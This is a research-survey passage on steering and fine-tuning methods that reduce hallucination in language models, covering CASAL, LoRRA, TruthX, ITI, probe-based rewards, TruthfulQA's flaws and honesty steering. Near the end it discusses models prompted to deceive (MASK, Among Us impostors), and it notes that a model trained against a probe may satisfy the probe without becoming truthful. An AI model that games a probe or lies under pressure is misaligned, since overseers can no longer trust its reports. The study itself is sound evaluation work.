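| CASAL | 19.89% | 85.11% | 7.29% | 95.34% | 6.84% | 89.90% |

On TriviaQA and EntityQA, CASAL caused no extra refusals and hardly changed accuracy. On PopQA, accuracy on known questions fell from 91.08% to 85.11%, a larger drop than with DPO. Refusals rose by less than two points, which doesn't obviously explain the six-point drop in accuracy.

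The scoring is part of the difficulty. For the untrained model on PopQA, the shares of refusals and correct answers add up to 109%. If both shares describe the same replies, at least 9% of those replies contained both a refusal phrase and the right answer. This can easily happen because the list of refusal phrases includes ordinary ones such as "difficult to". Some of the lost accuracy may come from questions where the model used to hedge and then answer correctly, but now only hedges.

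The same scoring can hide false statements. After training, Llama replied to a question about the mother of Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, that it did not have information on such a person, then described a Duke of Nemours who supposedly lived from 1868 to 1926. The scoring counts this reply as an abstention because it contains the phrase "do not have". It also counts a lucky right answer to an unknown question as a hallucination.

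CASAL hallucinated as little with 640 training examples as SFT, DPO and GRPO did with 12,800. When all the methods had plenty of data, the differences were small. On the web part of TriviaQA, the hallucination rates were 32% for CASAL and 33–35% for the others, and on the second PopQA group all four were between 23% and 25%. Sorting questions into known and unknown, which SFT and DPO also do, therefore seems to account for much of the reduction in hallucinations. The activation targets reduce the amount of training data needed and, on TriviaQA, the number of needless refusals.

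Yang and colleagues also report that the known and unknown activations moved further apart during training, as expected, since the loss directly rewards separation. They found that this separation closely tracked the fall in hallucinations, which suggests that the later layers respond to the separation by producing refusals. This fits what Ferrando and colleagues saw when they added their directions by hand.

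The loss applies only at the last token of a question, but the new weights process every token the model reads or writes, so training could have damaged other abilities. Scores on general knowledge, maths and science benchmarks all stayed within half a point of the original model's.

### Other datasets, images and mixtures of experts

The transfer from TriviaQA to EntityQA is the best test of whether CASAL generalizes. TriviaQA has trivia questions on many subjects, while EntityQA has Ferrando and colleagues' questions about players, films, cities and songs. On EntityQA, the reported hallucination rate fell from 50.7% to 11.7%, a larger drop than on the training data.

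However, the untrained model's figures in that comparison are doubtful. Its results on EntityQA, 50.74% hallucinations and 95.82% accuracy, are the same as those for the web part of TriviaQA, and elsewhere in the paper its accuracy on EntityQA is 88.59%. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the comparison between trained models doesn't depend on these figures. After training on TriviaQA, the hallucination rate on EntityQA was 11.7% with CASAL, 12.8% with GRPO, 18.3% with DPO and 23.1% with SFT. CASAL also refused the smallest share of known questions, 13.8%, compared with 17–30% for the others.

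Yang and colleagues also applied CASAL to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They changed only the part that processes text. On photographs of landmarks, the hallucination rate fell by 45 points, and refusals on known questions did not increase. On photographs of dishes, it fell by 39 points, but refusals on known questions rose from 14% to 25%. Accuracy on those questions reportedly rose too, from 77% to 90%. Refusals and right answers again add up to more than 100%, so it is hard to tell how many known dishes the trained model names correctly.

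In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward module consists of many parallel networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The information that separates known from unknown questions could therefore be scattered among the experts. But in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, known and unknown questions mostly went through the same experts. Yang and colleagues trained the experts in one layer without training the router. Hallucinations fell by 42.9%, and accuracy on known questions did not change.

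All these tests use short questions with one expected answer. Yang and colleagues have not tested CASAL on long answers or on models that reason step by step. Testing it on reasoning models matters more now than it would have in 2024, because reasoning can recover many facts that a model fails to recall directly. A layer trained to make the model abstain at the end of the question might stop it before it starts to reason.

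### Learning from truthful and untruthful instructions

Other methods train a model to be more truthful without sorting questions or labelling answers. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) finds its direction by comparing the model's activations under two instructions. The method takes ordinary questions and answers from a dataset for training assistants and puts each pair into the model three times: with no special instruction, with "Give a truthful answer" and with "Give an untruthful answer". The answer stays the same, so the activations differ only because of the instruction.

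For each token of the answer, at each chosen layer, they computed

v = h(truthful instruction) − h(untruthful instruction)  
t = h(no instruction) + αv.

They then trained the model so that its activations without any instruction match the targets t. The loss is the distance between these activations and the targets, measured only over the answer's tokens. They trained low-rank adapters rather than the full weight matrices. These adapters are small corrections that they could merge into the attention weights afterwards. They call the method Low-Rank Representation Adaptation, or LoRRA. Like CASAL, it trains a model to reproduce steered activations, but its vector differs for each token and comes from instructions instead of known and unknown questions.

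The table shows MC1 accuracy for two Llama-2 chat models. The fixed vector is a single direction computed in advance. The contrast vector method instead runs the model with both instructions on each new question and adds the difference.

| Model | Unedited | Fixed vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| 13 billion parameters | 35.9% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

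LoRRA kept about two thirds of the contrast vector's improvement while adding almost no computation, whereas the contrast vector more than triples the computation for each answer. LoRRA also clearly outperformed the fixed vector, which supports the idea that training can store an edit that varies with the input.

The training data contain no TruthfulQA questions, so the model can't have picked up the style of the benchmark's answers from that data. This is an advantage over ITI and TruthX, which both learn from half of the benchmark. An instruction to be truthful may still make a model more cautious, and caution alone helps on many TruthfulQA questions.

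Without truth labels, the direction can only reflect what the model represents as true. Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means stating what the model believes, and their training aims at honesty. It can correct a superstition that the model repeats but internally represents as false, but it could also strengthen an error that the model represents as true. The vector might also include features of role-play, since a model told to give untruthful answers is following an instruction to pretend.

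Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Representation Engineering*, replaced the fixed target with a classifier that learns along with the model. They were concerned that a vector or classifier computed once, from a few hundred examples, would pick up accidental features. Their classifier, or discriminator, is a small network with 512 hidden units. It reads the model's activations and estimates whether the prompt began with "Please give a truthful answer". Training alternates between two steps:

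1. Keep the model fixed and train the discriminator to tell prompts with the instruction from prompts without it.
2. Keep the discriminator fixed and train the model, through low-rank adapters, so that the discriminator classifies every prompt as having the instruction.

The loss in the second step is the average of −log D(x), where D(x) is the discriminator's probability that prompt x has the instruction. After each round, the discriminator trains again on the changed activations to find any remaining difference. Training can stop when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The model should then process a plain question much like one with an instruction to answer truthfully.

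Training used 500 general instructions and no TruthfulQA questions. On the benchmark's multiple-choice version, accuracy rose from 30.35% to 52.14% for Llama-2-7B and from 40.51% to 60.10% for Mistral-7B, compared with 36.84% and 45.17% under ITI. The researchers also trained the models in the opposite direction, with a request for untruthful answers. Llama's accuracy fell to 11.75%, well below the 22.60% expected from guessing, so training had shifted it toward the false options. Mistral's accuracy fell to 22.03%, which is close to guessing, and general damage to the model could also explain the drop.

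These are larger improvements than LoRRA's, but the two papers used different set-ups. Both results are for multiple-choice questions, not written answers.

### Adding a hallucination vector during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on poor data can make a model hallucinate more, and a direction can help limit this effect. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. An automatic procedure can extract such a vector from a plain-language description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait.

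Preventative steering adds the hallucination vector to the activations while the model trains on new data, then removes it when training ends. Suppose fitting the data requires a value of 5 along the hallucination direction and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to supply the missing 4. If the added vector supplies 3, the weights have to supply only 1. Once the vector is removed, the model is at 2 instead of 5.

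Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested how well this works on three models. They fine-tuned each one on data that encourage hallucination while adding the vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Without the vector, the fine-tuned models hallucinated in nearly all their answers. At the highest strength, the share was still 77.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, 94.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points across strengths, so the models could perhaps have tolerated a stronger vector.

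Tang and colleagues brought the trait below 6% in every model by subtracting the vector while the model ran. This doesn't establish that subtraction is more effective, because they used the original models, which had not learned from the bad data and hallucinated much less from the start. In Llama, subtraction at the highest strength also reduced the coherence of the answers to 40%.

Tang and colleagues found that the vector had a much larger effect on how often the models complied with harmful requests, which they measured with the HarmBench benchmark. As the vector's strength increased from 0 to 3, the compliance rate fell from 61.0% to 22.0% for Llama, from 72.3% to 4.4% for the smaller Qwen model and from 91.2% to 6.3% for the larger one. Most of this drop came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96%. The fine-tuning data had probably weakened the models'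 refusals, and the vector prevented much of that. Each result comes from a single run.

Although the change happened to be an improvement in these models, it shows that a vector extracted for hallucination can carry a lot of information about refusal. CASAL also changes when a model declines to answer, but its published tests don't cover harmful requests, so a similar side effect could have gone unnoticed.

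### Probe scores as a reward

A probe can also score a model's outputs in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Judging factual claims normally takes a lot of work, because someone or something has to look them up. Probes take less work, so Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used them as a substitute in *Features as Rewards*. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own long answers.

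The researchers collected the model's answers to questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them by searching the web. The researchers used the results as labels to train four probes on the original model's activations. One finds the claims in a text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. The other two judge repairs, with one scoring retractions and the other scoring corrections. The probes weigh information from several tokens, so they are more complex than a single direction.

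When the second probe flags a claim, the model receives a request to reconsider it. The model can keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and it writes a short text to match. The reward for a retraction or correction is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score.

The original model graded legibility and relevance, and the probe score came from its activations as it read the text. Training ran for 360 steps.

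A model trained against a probe may learn to satisfy the probe without becoming truthful. Prasad and colleagues therefore used Gemini's web searches instead of the probes to count the remaining false claims. Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both the probes and the count, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only a small part of this came from better first drafts. With no probes running, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims than the original. Another 13 points came from claims that it successfully retracted or corrected. The largest part, 35 points, came from placing these repairs in the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the text more accurate. The 58% also depends on generating 32 versions of each repair and using the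 probes to help choose the best one.

Much of the benefit doesn't require reinforcement learning. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and with repairs placed in the text. The trained model achieved about the same reduction when its repairs stayed out of the text.

The main bottleneck is the probes, which caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. This means it corrected about 12% of all its false claims and retracted about 20%. As with CASAL, the model retracted claims more often than it corrected them.

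The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the 10% improvement in the model's own drafts did not come from saying less. Gemini's judgments did not clearly favor either model's answers. Most benchmark scores stayed within a point, but general knowledge on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Over the first 300 steps, rewards from the probes cost about $3,800, roughly 90 times less than the estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Using the probes to choose among 256 versions of each repair also gave a success rate almost 15 points higher than using Gemma's own written grades. Prasad and colleagues thus found in long answers the same kind of gap between activations and stated judgments that motivated steering.

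## Do the gains carry over to other benchmarks and models?

TruthX and ITI improve other benchmarks much less than they improve TruthfulQA, and in some tests they lower the score. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthX on TruthfulQA, then applied it to Natural Questions, TriviaQA and FACTOR without retraining. Each FACTOR item contains the start of a passage and several continuations, only one of which is factually correct. The model gets the item right if it assigns that continuation the highest probability. The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

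| Benchmark | Unedited | With TruthX | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 34.64% | 54.22% | 19.58 | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 54.90% | 59.60% | 4.70 | 10% |
| TriviaQA | 66.75% | 66.79% | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| FACTOR, news | 64.67% | 65.83% | 1.16 | 3% |
| FACTOR, expert | 64.83% | 65.25% | 0.42 | 1% |
| FACTOR, wiki | 56.95% | 57.18% | 0.23 | 0.5% |

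Only the gain on Natural Questions is sizeable. FACTOR has 1,036 news items and 2,994 wiki items, so TruthX got about 12 more right in one part and 7 more in the other. Differences this small may be due to chance. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* calculated that even with all 817 TruthfulQA questions, its tests would miss a true effect of 4.8 points one time in five. One method in that study gained 1 point on a sample of 100 questions but lost 2 points on the full set. Still, TruthX did not visibly lower scores on any of these benchmarks.

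### Conflicting results for ITI

Li and colleagues tested ITI on LLaMA-7B with the directions and strength they had chosen on TruthfulQA. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they took each true answer from the dataset and asked GPT-4 to write the most plausible false one. They counted the model as correct if it gave the true answer the higher probability.

Zhang and colleagues later ran ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat, as did *Steering When Necessary* (2025). *Steering When Necessary* reports MC2, the true answers' share of the total probability the model gives to all the listed answers. Each cell shows the score before and after ITI.

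| Benchmark | Li and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | *Steering When Necessary*, Llama-2-7B-Chat (MC2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 → 51.3 | 54.90 → 57.83 | 49.54 → 56.50 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 → 91.1 | 66.75 → 65.95 | 61.22 → 66.49 |
| MMLU | 35.71 → 40.16 | – | – |
| FACTOR, news | – | 64.67 → 53.28 | – |
| FACTOR, expert | – | 64.83 → 51.69 | – |
| FACTOR, wiki | – | 56.95 → 43.82 | – |

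The test by Li and colleagues has two answers per question, so guessing would be right half the time. On Natural Questions, LLaMA-7B scored slightly below chance before ITI and slightly above it, at 51.3%, with ITI. ITI made the model less likely to prefer GPT-4's false answers, but a score this close to chance is little evidence that the model could recognise the true ones.

The TriviaQA tests also differed in difficulty. The older LLaMA-7B scored 89.6% without steering, while the newer Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 66.75%. The later test probably used harder false answers or a different prompt.

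FACTOR, unlike the other benchmarks, has the model continue a passage instead of answering a question. ITI adds the same constants to every token, and those constants come from short answers to questions. They may shift the probabilities of news and encyclopedia text in ways unrelated to truth. Li and colleagues think ITI probably improved MMLU scores because MMLU's questions have a similar format to TruthfulQA's, but the gain on Natural Questions was slightly larger.

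The version of ITI that Zhang and colleagues used is another likely reason for the losses of 11 to 13 points. They relied on publicly released models and outputs, and in their tests ITI barely helped even on TruthfulQA, the benchmark it was trained on. MC1 stayed at 34.64%, and True\*Info rose only from 31.90% to 32.44%. These tests therefore can't show how well ITI's usual gains transfer, and the comparison may exaggerate TruthX's advantage. *Steering When Necessary* found gains of 5 to 7 points with ITI on the same chat model.

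Hu and colleagues also report the FACTOR losses, but their five scores for "LLaMA-7B + ITI" match those of Zhang and colleagues for Llama-2-7B-Chat to the second decimal. Both sets of scores almost certainly come from the same run, so this is not a second confirmation.

A larger gain on TruthfulQA did not bring a larger gain on Natural Questions. TruthX raised TruthfulQA MC1 by 19.6 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and ITI raised it by 3.1 points on LLaMA-7B. Yet each method's paper reports the same 4.7-point gain on Natural Questions. The models differ, but most of TruthX's additional gain over ITI on TruthfulQA doesn't seem to carry over to Natural Questions.

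### TruthX in other hands

Hu and colleagues reproduced TruthX's MC1 score on the base model Llama-2-7B and also tested TruthX on two parts of FACTOR. Accuracy on wiki passages rose from 58.65% to 62.26%, but accuracy on news fell from 72.20% to 63.70%. The drop is about 88 of the 1,036 news items, too many to be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that TruthX overfits TruthfulQA. Zhang and colleagues reported FACTOR results only for the chat model, which started 7.5 points lower on news, so the two results don't contradict each other, but "no visible harm" doesn't hold for every model.

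Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning method had nearly the opposite effect, raising accuracy by 2.7 points on news and 2.4 on wiki while leaving MC1 on TruthfulQA almost unchanged (24.60% before, 24.48% after). A method's TruthfulQA score is therefore a poor guide to its effect on factual accuracy in ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues ran TruthX as a comparison for TruthFlow and found a much smaller gain on TruthfulQA than Zhang and colleagues had reported. TruthX raised True\*Info by about 5 points over the unedited model, to 49.5%, compared with a gain of almost 34 points in the original paper. The TruthFlow tests used GPT-4 as the judge and gave the unedited model a much higher score, which left less room for improvement. MC1 with TruthX was 31.5%, compared with 54.2% in the original paper. A weaker edit could explain much of that gap, since Zhang and colleagues used a strength of 4.5 for multiple-choice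 questions but 1.0 for written answers.

Wang and colleagues also note that TruthX did not provide its training code. Other groups can run the finished editors, but they would have to write their own training code to test whether training reliably produces the same result.

### Answers the model writes itself

All these scores except True\*Info come from ranking listed answers by probability, so they don't show what the model would write. Suppose a model gives the listed true answer a probability of 1%, the listed false answer 2%, and an unlisted false answer 20%. An edit that raises the true answer to 3% turns a failure into a success on the benchmark, but a user would still get the unlisted false answer.

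Whether an edit appears to help can depend on whether the test uses free-form answers or multiple choice. In TruthFlow's transfer test, ITI mostly raised multiple-choice scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA but lowered True\*Info, which scores free-form answers, on both.

*HACK* (2025) steered models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and counted how many of the written answers contained the correct one. Steering corrected some errors on facts the model held, but did not help with facts it lacked. Many errors on trivia questions come from facts the model lacks, which may be one reason steering helps less there than on TruthfulQA.

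Steering in *HACK* also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. It worked best on the attention heads, where it lowered accuracy on previously correct answers by up to 7%. Steering the residual stream did much more damage. Even a 7% loss matters if the model is usually right. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, a 7% loss would make 49 of those answers wrong, and steering would have to correct 49 of the 300 errors to keep overall accuracy the same.

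In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from steering. They tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions, adding a mean-difference vector from the same task. None of the six strengths they tried corrected a wrong answer in any model.

However, their edit was much weaker than ITI's. It changed one layer at one position, the end of the prompt, by at most three standard deviations, while ITI shifts 48 heads by about 15 standard deviations at every token. Even the most accurate of the seven models, Qwen2.5-7B, got more than a third of the questions wrong. An edit that changed many of those wrong answers would probably have corrected a few by chance, so this one may have left most answers unchanged. The result shows that a brief, weak edit isn't enough, but it provides little evidence about stronger steering.

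### Biographies and medical answers

Long answers need a different kind of score because they usually mix true and false claims. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into single facts and calculates the percentage that a reliable source supports. ChatGPT's biographies scored only 58%. According to *Integrative Decoding* (2024), factual accuracy is harder to improve in longer answers. The three benchmarks it uses, from easiest to hardest, are TruthfulQA (answers of about a sentence), short biographies, and detailed descriptions (often over a thousand tokens).

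In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ITI on short biographies of 59 people and on questions about 50 medical conditions. They first fine-tuned Llama-1-7B and Llama-2-7B on each task, then added ITI. The table gives the average number of facts per answer, before and after steering.

| Model and task | Correct facts | False facts | Share correct |
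|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.78 → 11.67 | 12.16 → 6.69 | 56.8% → 66.9% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.19 → 18.50 | 5.19 → 5.75 | 70.1% → 76.0% |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.75 → 8.91 | 6.31 → 5.16 | 63.0% → 63.3% |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.75 → 10.97 | 6.75 → 4.06 | 63.5% → 73.0% |

Steering raised the share of claims that were correct by 6 to 10 percentage points in three of the four cases. In Llama-1's biographies, it removed almost half of the false claims and 15% of the correct ones. In Llama-1's medical answers, correct and false claims fell by about the same proportion, so accuracy did not improve. Llama-2's biographies became longer, with 50% more correct claims and slightly more false ones.

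These are the best results for steering on long text, but they don't show that a direction learned from TruthfulQA transfers to it, because Tian and colleagues learned new directions for this test from correct and incorrect facts in the models' own biographies and medical answers. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their TruthfulQA edits on such answers.

### From one model to another

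A TruthX editor usually works on close relatives of the model it was trained on and fails on other models. Zhang and colleagues trained an editor for each of 12 models with activations of 4,096 numbers, then tested every editor on every model. The next table shows the MC1 score of Llama-2-7B-Chat with each editor, compared with 34.64% without editing.

| Editor trained on | MC1 of Llama-2-7B-Chat |
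|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat itself | 54.22% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 47.49% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.65% |
| ChatGLM3-6B-Base | 29.38% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 29.25% |
| Alpaca-7B | 25.46% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.87% |
| Llama-1-7B | 22.89% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 18.24% |
| Baichuan2-7B-Base | 13.22% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 9.30% |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 6.24% |

The editors that helped came from Llama-2-7B, the base model for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B. Across the full set, editors transferred between different models with the same base raised MC1 in 17 of 18 cases. Editors transferred between unrelated models lowered MC1 in 110 of 114 cases and raised it in only one, by 0.6 points. Llama-1 and Llama-2 count as unrelated here because Meta trained Llama-2 from scratch.

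Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines the truthfulness direction and that fine-tuning changes it little. Someone who fine-tunes Llama-2 can therefore reuse an existing editor. The failures between families could occur even if the families represent truth in the same way and equally clearly. Two models trained from different random starting points can store the same information in different entries of the vector, so an editor trained on one wouldn't work on the other's activations. Translating between the two spaces first would be a fairer test of whether the families represent truth differently.

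Most of the mismatched editors brought MC1 close to chance, as general damage to the model would. But scores of 9.30% and 6.24% are well below chance, and below the 15.54% that Llama-2-7B-Chat scored with its own editor reversed. An unrelated editor would not be expected to favor false answers so strongly. MC1's scoring method may partly explain these results. A badly damaged model might give every token a probability of about one in a thousand, which would make a five-token answer a thousand times more probable than a six-token one. The shortest answer would then get the highest probability, and *Judging by the Cover* notes that TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be slightly longer than its false ones.

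### TruthfulQA as training data and test

ITI and TruthX use TruthfulQA for both training and testing, so a flaw in the benchmark can distort the direction they learn and then inflate the test scores that direction gets.

The most widely discussed flaw in TruthfulQA affects the ITI and TruthX results least. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, and Mark Kurzeja showed that two tricks can often find the correct answer in the multiple-choice version, even without the question. The first is to discard any answer that implies another. "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "Water can be turned into wine", so if the first were correct, both would be, and only one option can be correct. The second trick is to pick the answer that differs most from the rest. The often-quoted accuracy of 79.6% is what the tricks could achieve in theory, and a working version got about two thirds of the questions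 right. Neither trick works in the ITI and TruthX tests, because the model scores each answer separately.

TruthfulQA's creators responded in January 2025 with a two-option version, described in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. They chose each false answer by hand to express the misconception in question, and matched its format and length to the true answer where possible. They consider past results likely valid, but their comparison did not include edits learned from the benchmark.

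The new version still contains cues that such an edit could learn. The style classifier in *Judging by the Cover* reached 68.9% without the questions, and 62.5% when its count of negations was also removed. No other single cue mattered nearly as much. The paper also cites a 4-billion-parameter language model that reached 83% after fine-tuning on the answer options alone. Some of that accuracy must come from knowledge, since a model can recognise many false claims without seeing the question. Negation isn't purely a matter of style either, because "No" is often the right reply to a question based on a misconception.

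A learned preference for denials and cautious wording would produce much of the pattern in the transfer tests. It would help on both halves of TruthfulQA and do little for trivia questions answered with a name or a date. But a real truthfulness direction could produce a similar pattern, because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions that a model may be able to correct, while trivia questions more often expose missing facts. The small gains elsewhere fit both explanations, but they do show that a 20-point gain on TruthfulQA can't be taken as the size of the improvement in truthfulness generally.

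Other benchmarks can have the same problem. In HaluEval's question-answering data, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, and the same six style features separate them with an AUROC of 0.973. Spectral editing learned its directions from HaluEval, so those directions may partly reflect answer length. The false answers that GPT-4 wrote for ITI's transfer test could also differ in style from the true ones.

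*Judging by the Cover* provides a cleaned subset of TruthfulQA that keeps 476 of the 790 question pairs in the two-option version. The style classifier is right only 52.2% of the time on this subset, yet 14 open models rank in nearly the same order as on the full set (rank correlation 0.915). If an edit mainly captures style, it should lose much of its advantage on the subset, especially after retraining on the cleaned pairs.

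## Is steering better than prompting or fine-tuning, and what does it cost?

A good prompt or a little fine-tuning usually works at least as well as steering for getting correct answers from capable models. Even on the weak LLaMA-7B, the steering method ITI scored below few-shot prompting with the same data. Steering has a clearer advantage when the prompt pushes the model to deceive, because adding an instruction to be honest would then conflict with the instruction to lie.

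### Trained vectors on Gemini

The most informative comparison comes from a Google DeepMind team that tried to make Gemini 1.5 more factual with steering vectors. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja described the work in 2025 on Turner's blog, TurnTrout. The team used bi-directional preference optimisation (BIDPO), a method from *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* by Cao, Zhang and colleagues.

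BIDPO trains the vector instead of computing it by averaging activations. Each training question comes with a correct and an incorrect answer. Gradient descent adjusts the vector so that adding it at one layer makes the correct answer more likely and the incorrect one less likely, and subtracting it does the reverse. The model's weights stay fixed.

The team trained the steering method on 256 TruthfulQA questions. For comparison, they used the same data as examples in the prompt and as training data for a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The table shows multiple-choice accuracy before and after Google updated the model.

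| Method | Gemini 1.5 Flash, first version | Gemini 1.5, updated version |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| BIDPO vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

The steering vector worked about equally well on both versions of the model. Prompting did 16 points better on the second version, because the first was poor at learning from examples in its prompt. Steering had looked impressive on the first version mainly because prompting worked poorly there.

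Other early successes disappeared. On the first version, a judge model preferred the steered model's written answers in 56.6% of comparisons. On the updated version, steering made written answers slightly worse, which the team confirmed by rating pairs of answers without knowing which were steered. An internal client also switched from strongly preferring steered models to strongly preferring models with a system prompt.

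The team later found that the labels were reversed on one part of HaluEval, where the vector had also seemed to raise accuracy from 25% to 56%. If each question had two possible answers, the vector actually lowered accuracy from 75% to 44%.

Turner and Kurzeja also doubt that TruthfulQA measures factuality well enough to show which method is better. The vector, the prompt and the adapter may all reflect simple patterns in the answers. The experiment therefore compares only how well the three methods do on TruthfulQA, where steering came last on the better model.

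### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested how well each method made the model work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions, using 500 concepts. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets zero on any of them scores zero overall. The researchers chose each steering strength using separate prompts.

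| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit in a small subspace) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 |
| Probe weights | 0.098 |

Steering with the mean difference scored higher than steering with the probe weights, as it did with ITI, but only about a quarter as high as prompting. Training the direction more than doubled the score. ITI and contrastive activation addition don't train their vectors this way, so they probably perform well below what steering can achieve.

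AxBench is only indirect evidence about truthfulness. A prompt can name the concept an answer should contain, but an instruction to "be accurate" doesn't identify the true answer. Prompting's lead over steering could therefore be smaller on factual questions.

Better steering methods have also changed the ranking. According to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), directions from sparse autoencoders, which did poorly in the original test, can match LoRA if researchers select and label them better. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an edit to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, with a different strength for each token. This edit compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, but prompting remained better on IFEval, which has more complex instructions.

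### Steering against an instruction to lie

The best results for steering concern honesty, not factual accuracy. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues trained a probe on 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B had to report its own mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. One version of the system prompt asked for a truthful report, and the other told the model to deflect. The probe separates the activations of the honest and dishonest replies, which gives a unit-length direction v and a boundary m.

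For each token, the method computes the projection ρ = h · v, which measures how far the activation h lies along the honesty direction. If ρ is at or above m, the token stays unchanged. If ρ is below m, one of two rules applies:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v (move to a target)  
h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v (mirror across the boundary).

The target is s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺, where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest projections. The researchers used α = 36 for the target rule and α = 4 for the mirror rule.

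The target rule moves borderline tokens much further than the mirror rule does. Suppose the boundary is 0 and the honest projections have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The target is then 2 + 36 × 0.5 = 20. The target rule would move a token at −0.1 to 20, while the mirror rule would move it only to 0.7. In Llama, many tokens in ordinary text fall close to the boundary or below it, so the target rule makes large edits where nothing is wrong.

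The next table compares both rules with a fixed vector. MASK measures honesty under pressure to lie. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers over the unsteered model's on ordinary requests, so 50% means no loss of quality. The figures come from the researchers' own summary, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*.

| Method | Honest answers on MASK | MMLU | Win rate |
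|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 82.2% | – |
| Fixed vector | 77.1% | about 69% | 9% |
| Target rule | 81.2% | 65.8% | 9% |
| Mirror rule | 75.5% | 78.9% | 42% |

The often-quoted rise to 81.2% therefore came with a 16-point loss on MMLU. The mirror rule made the model almost as honest as the fixed vector did, and lowered its MMLU score by about 3 points instead of 13. On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the target rule did not cause this damage.

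The same trade-off affects another of the paper's results. In Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty, but the target rule also lowers the model's MMLU score by 16 points and may make it play worse, so the 80% figure is safer evidence for their explanation.

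*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by testing whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. A false statement that matches the model's beliefs counts as honest, so a higher MASK score doesn't mean fewer hallucinations. Larger models were more accurate on the benchmark but not more honest.

In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025), steering also improved honesty scores on MASK in six of seven models. The method spreads the edit over many layers, with a strength that follows a bell curve. These results compare steering with no steering, so they don't show whether a well-written honesty prompt would have done as well.

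Studies that compare steering directly with prompting and fine-tuning disagree. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a study by Anthropic researchers, found that honesty fine-tuning raised honest answers from 27% to 65%, according to a summary of the paper. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* reports that fine-tuning and prompting did better than steering vectors in those tests. Herbster and colleagues got stronger results from steering, which they attribute to better training scenarios and a search over all layers.

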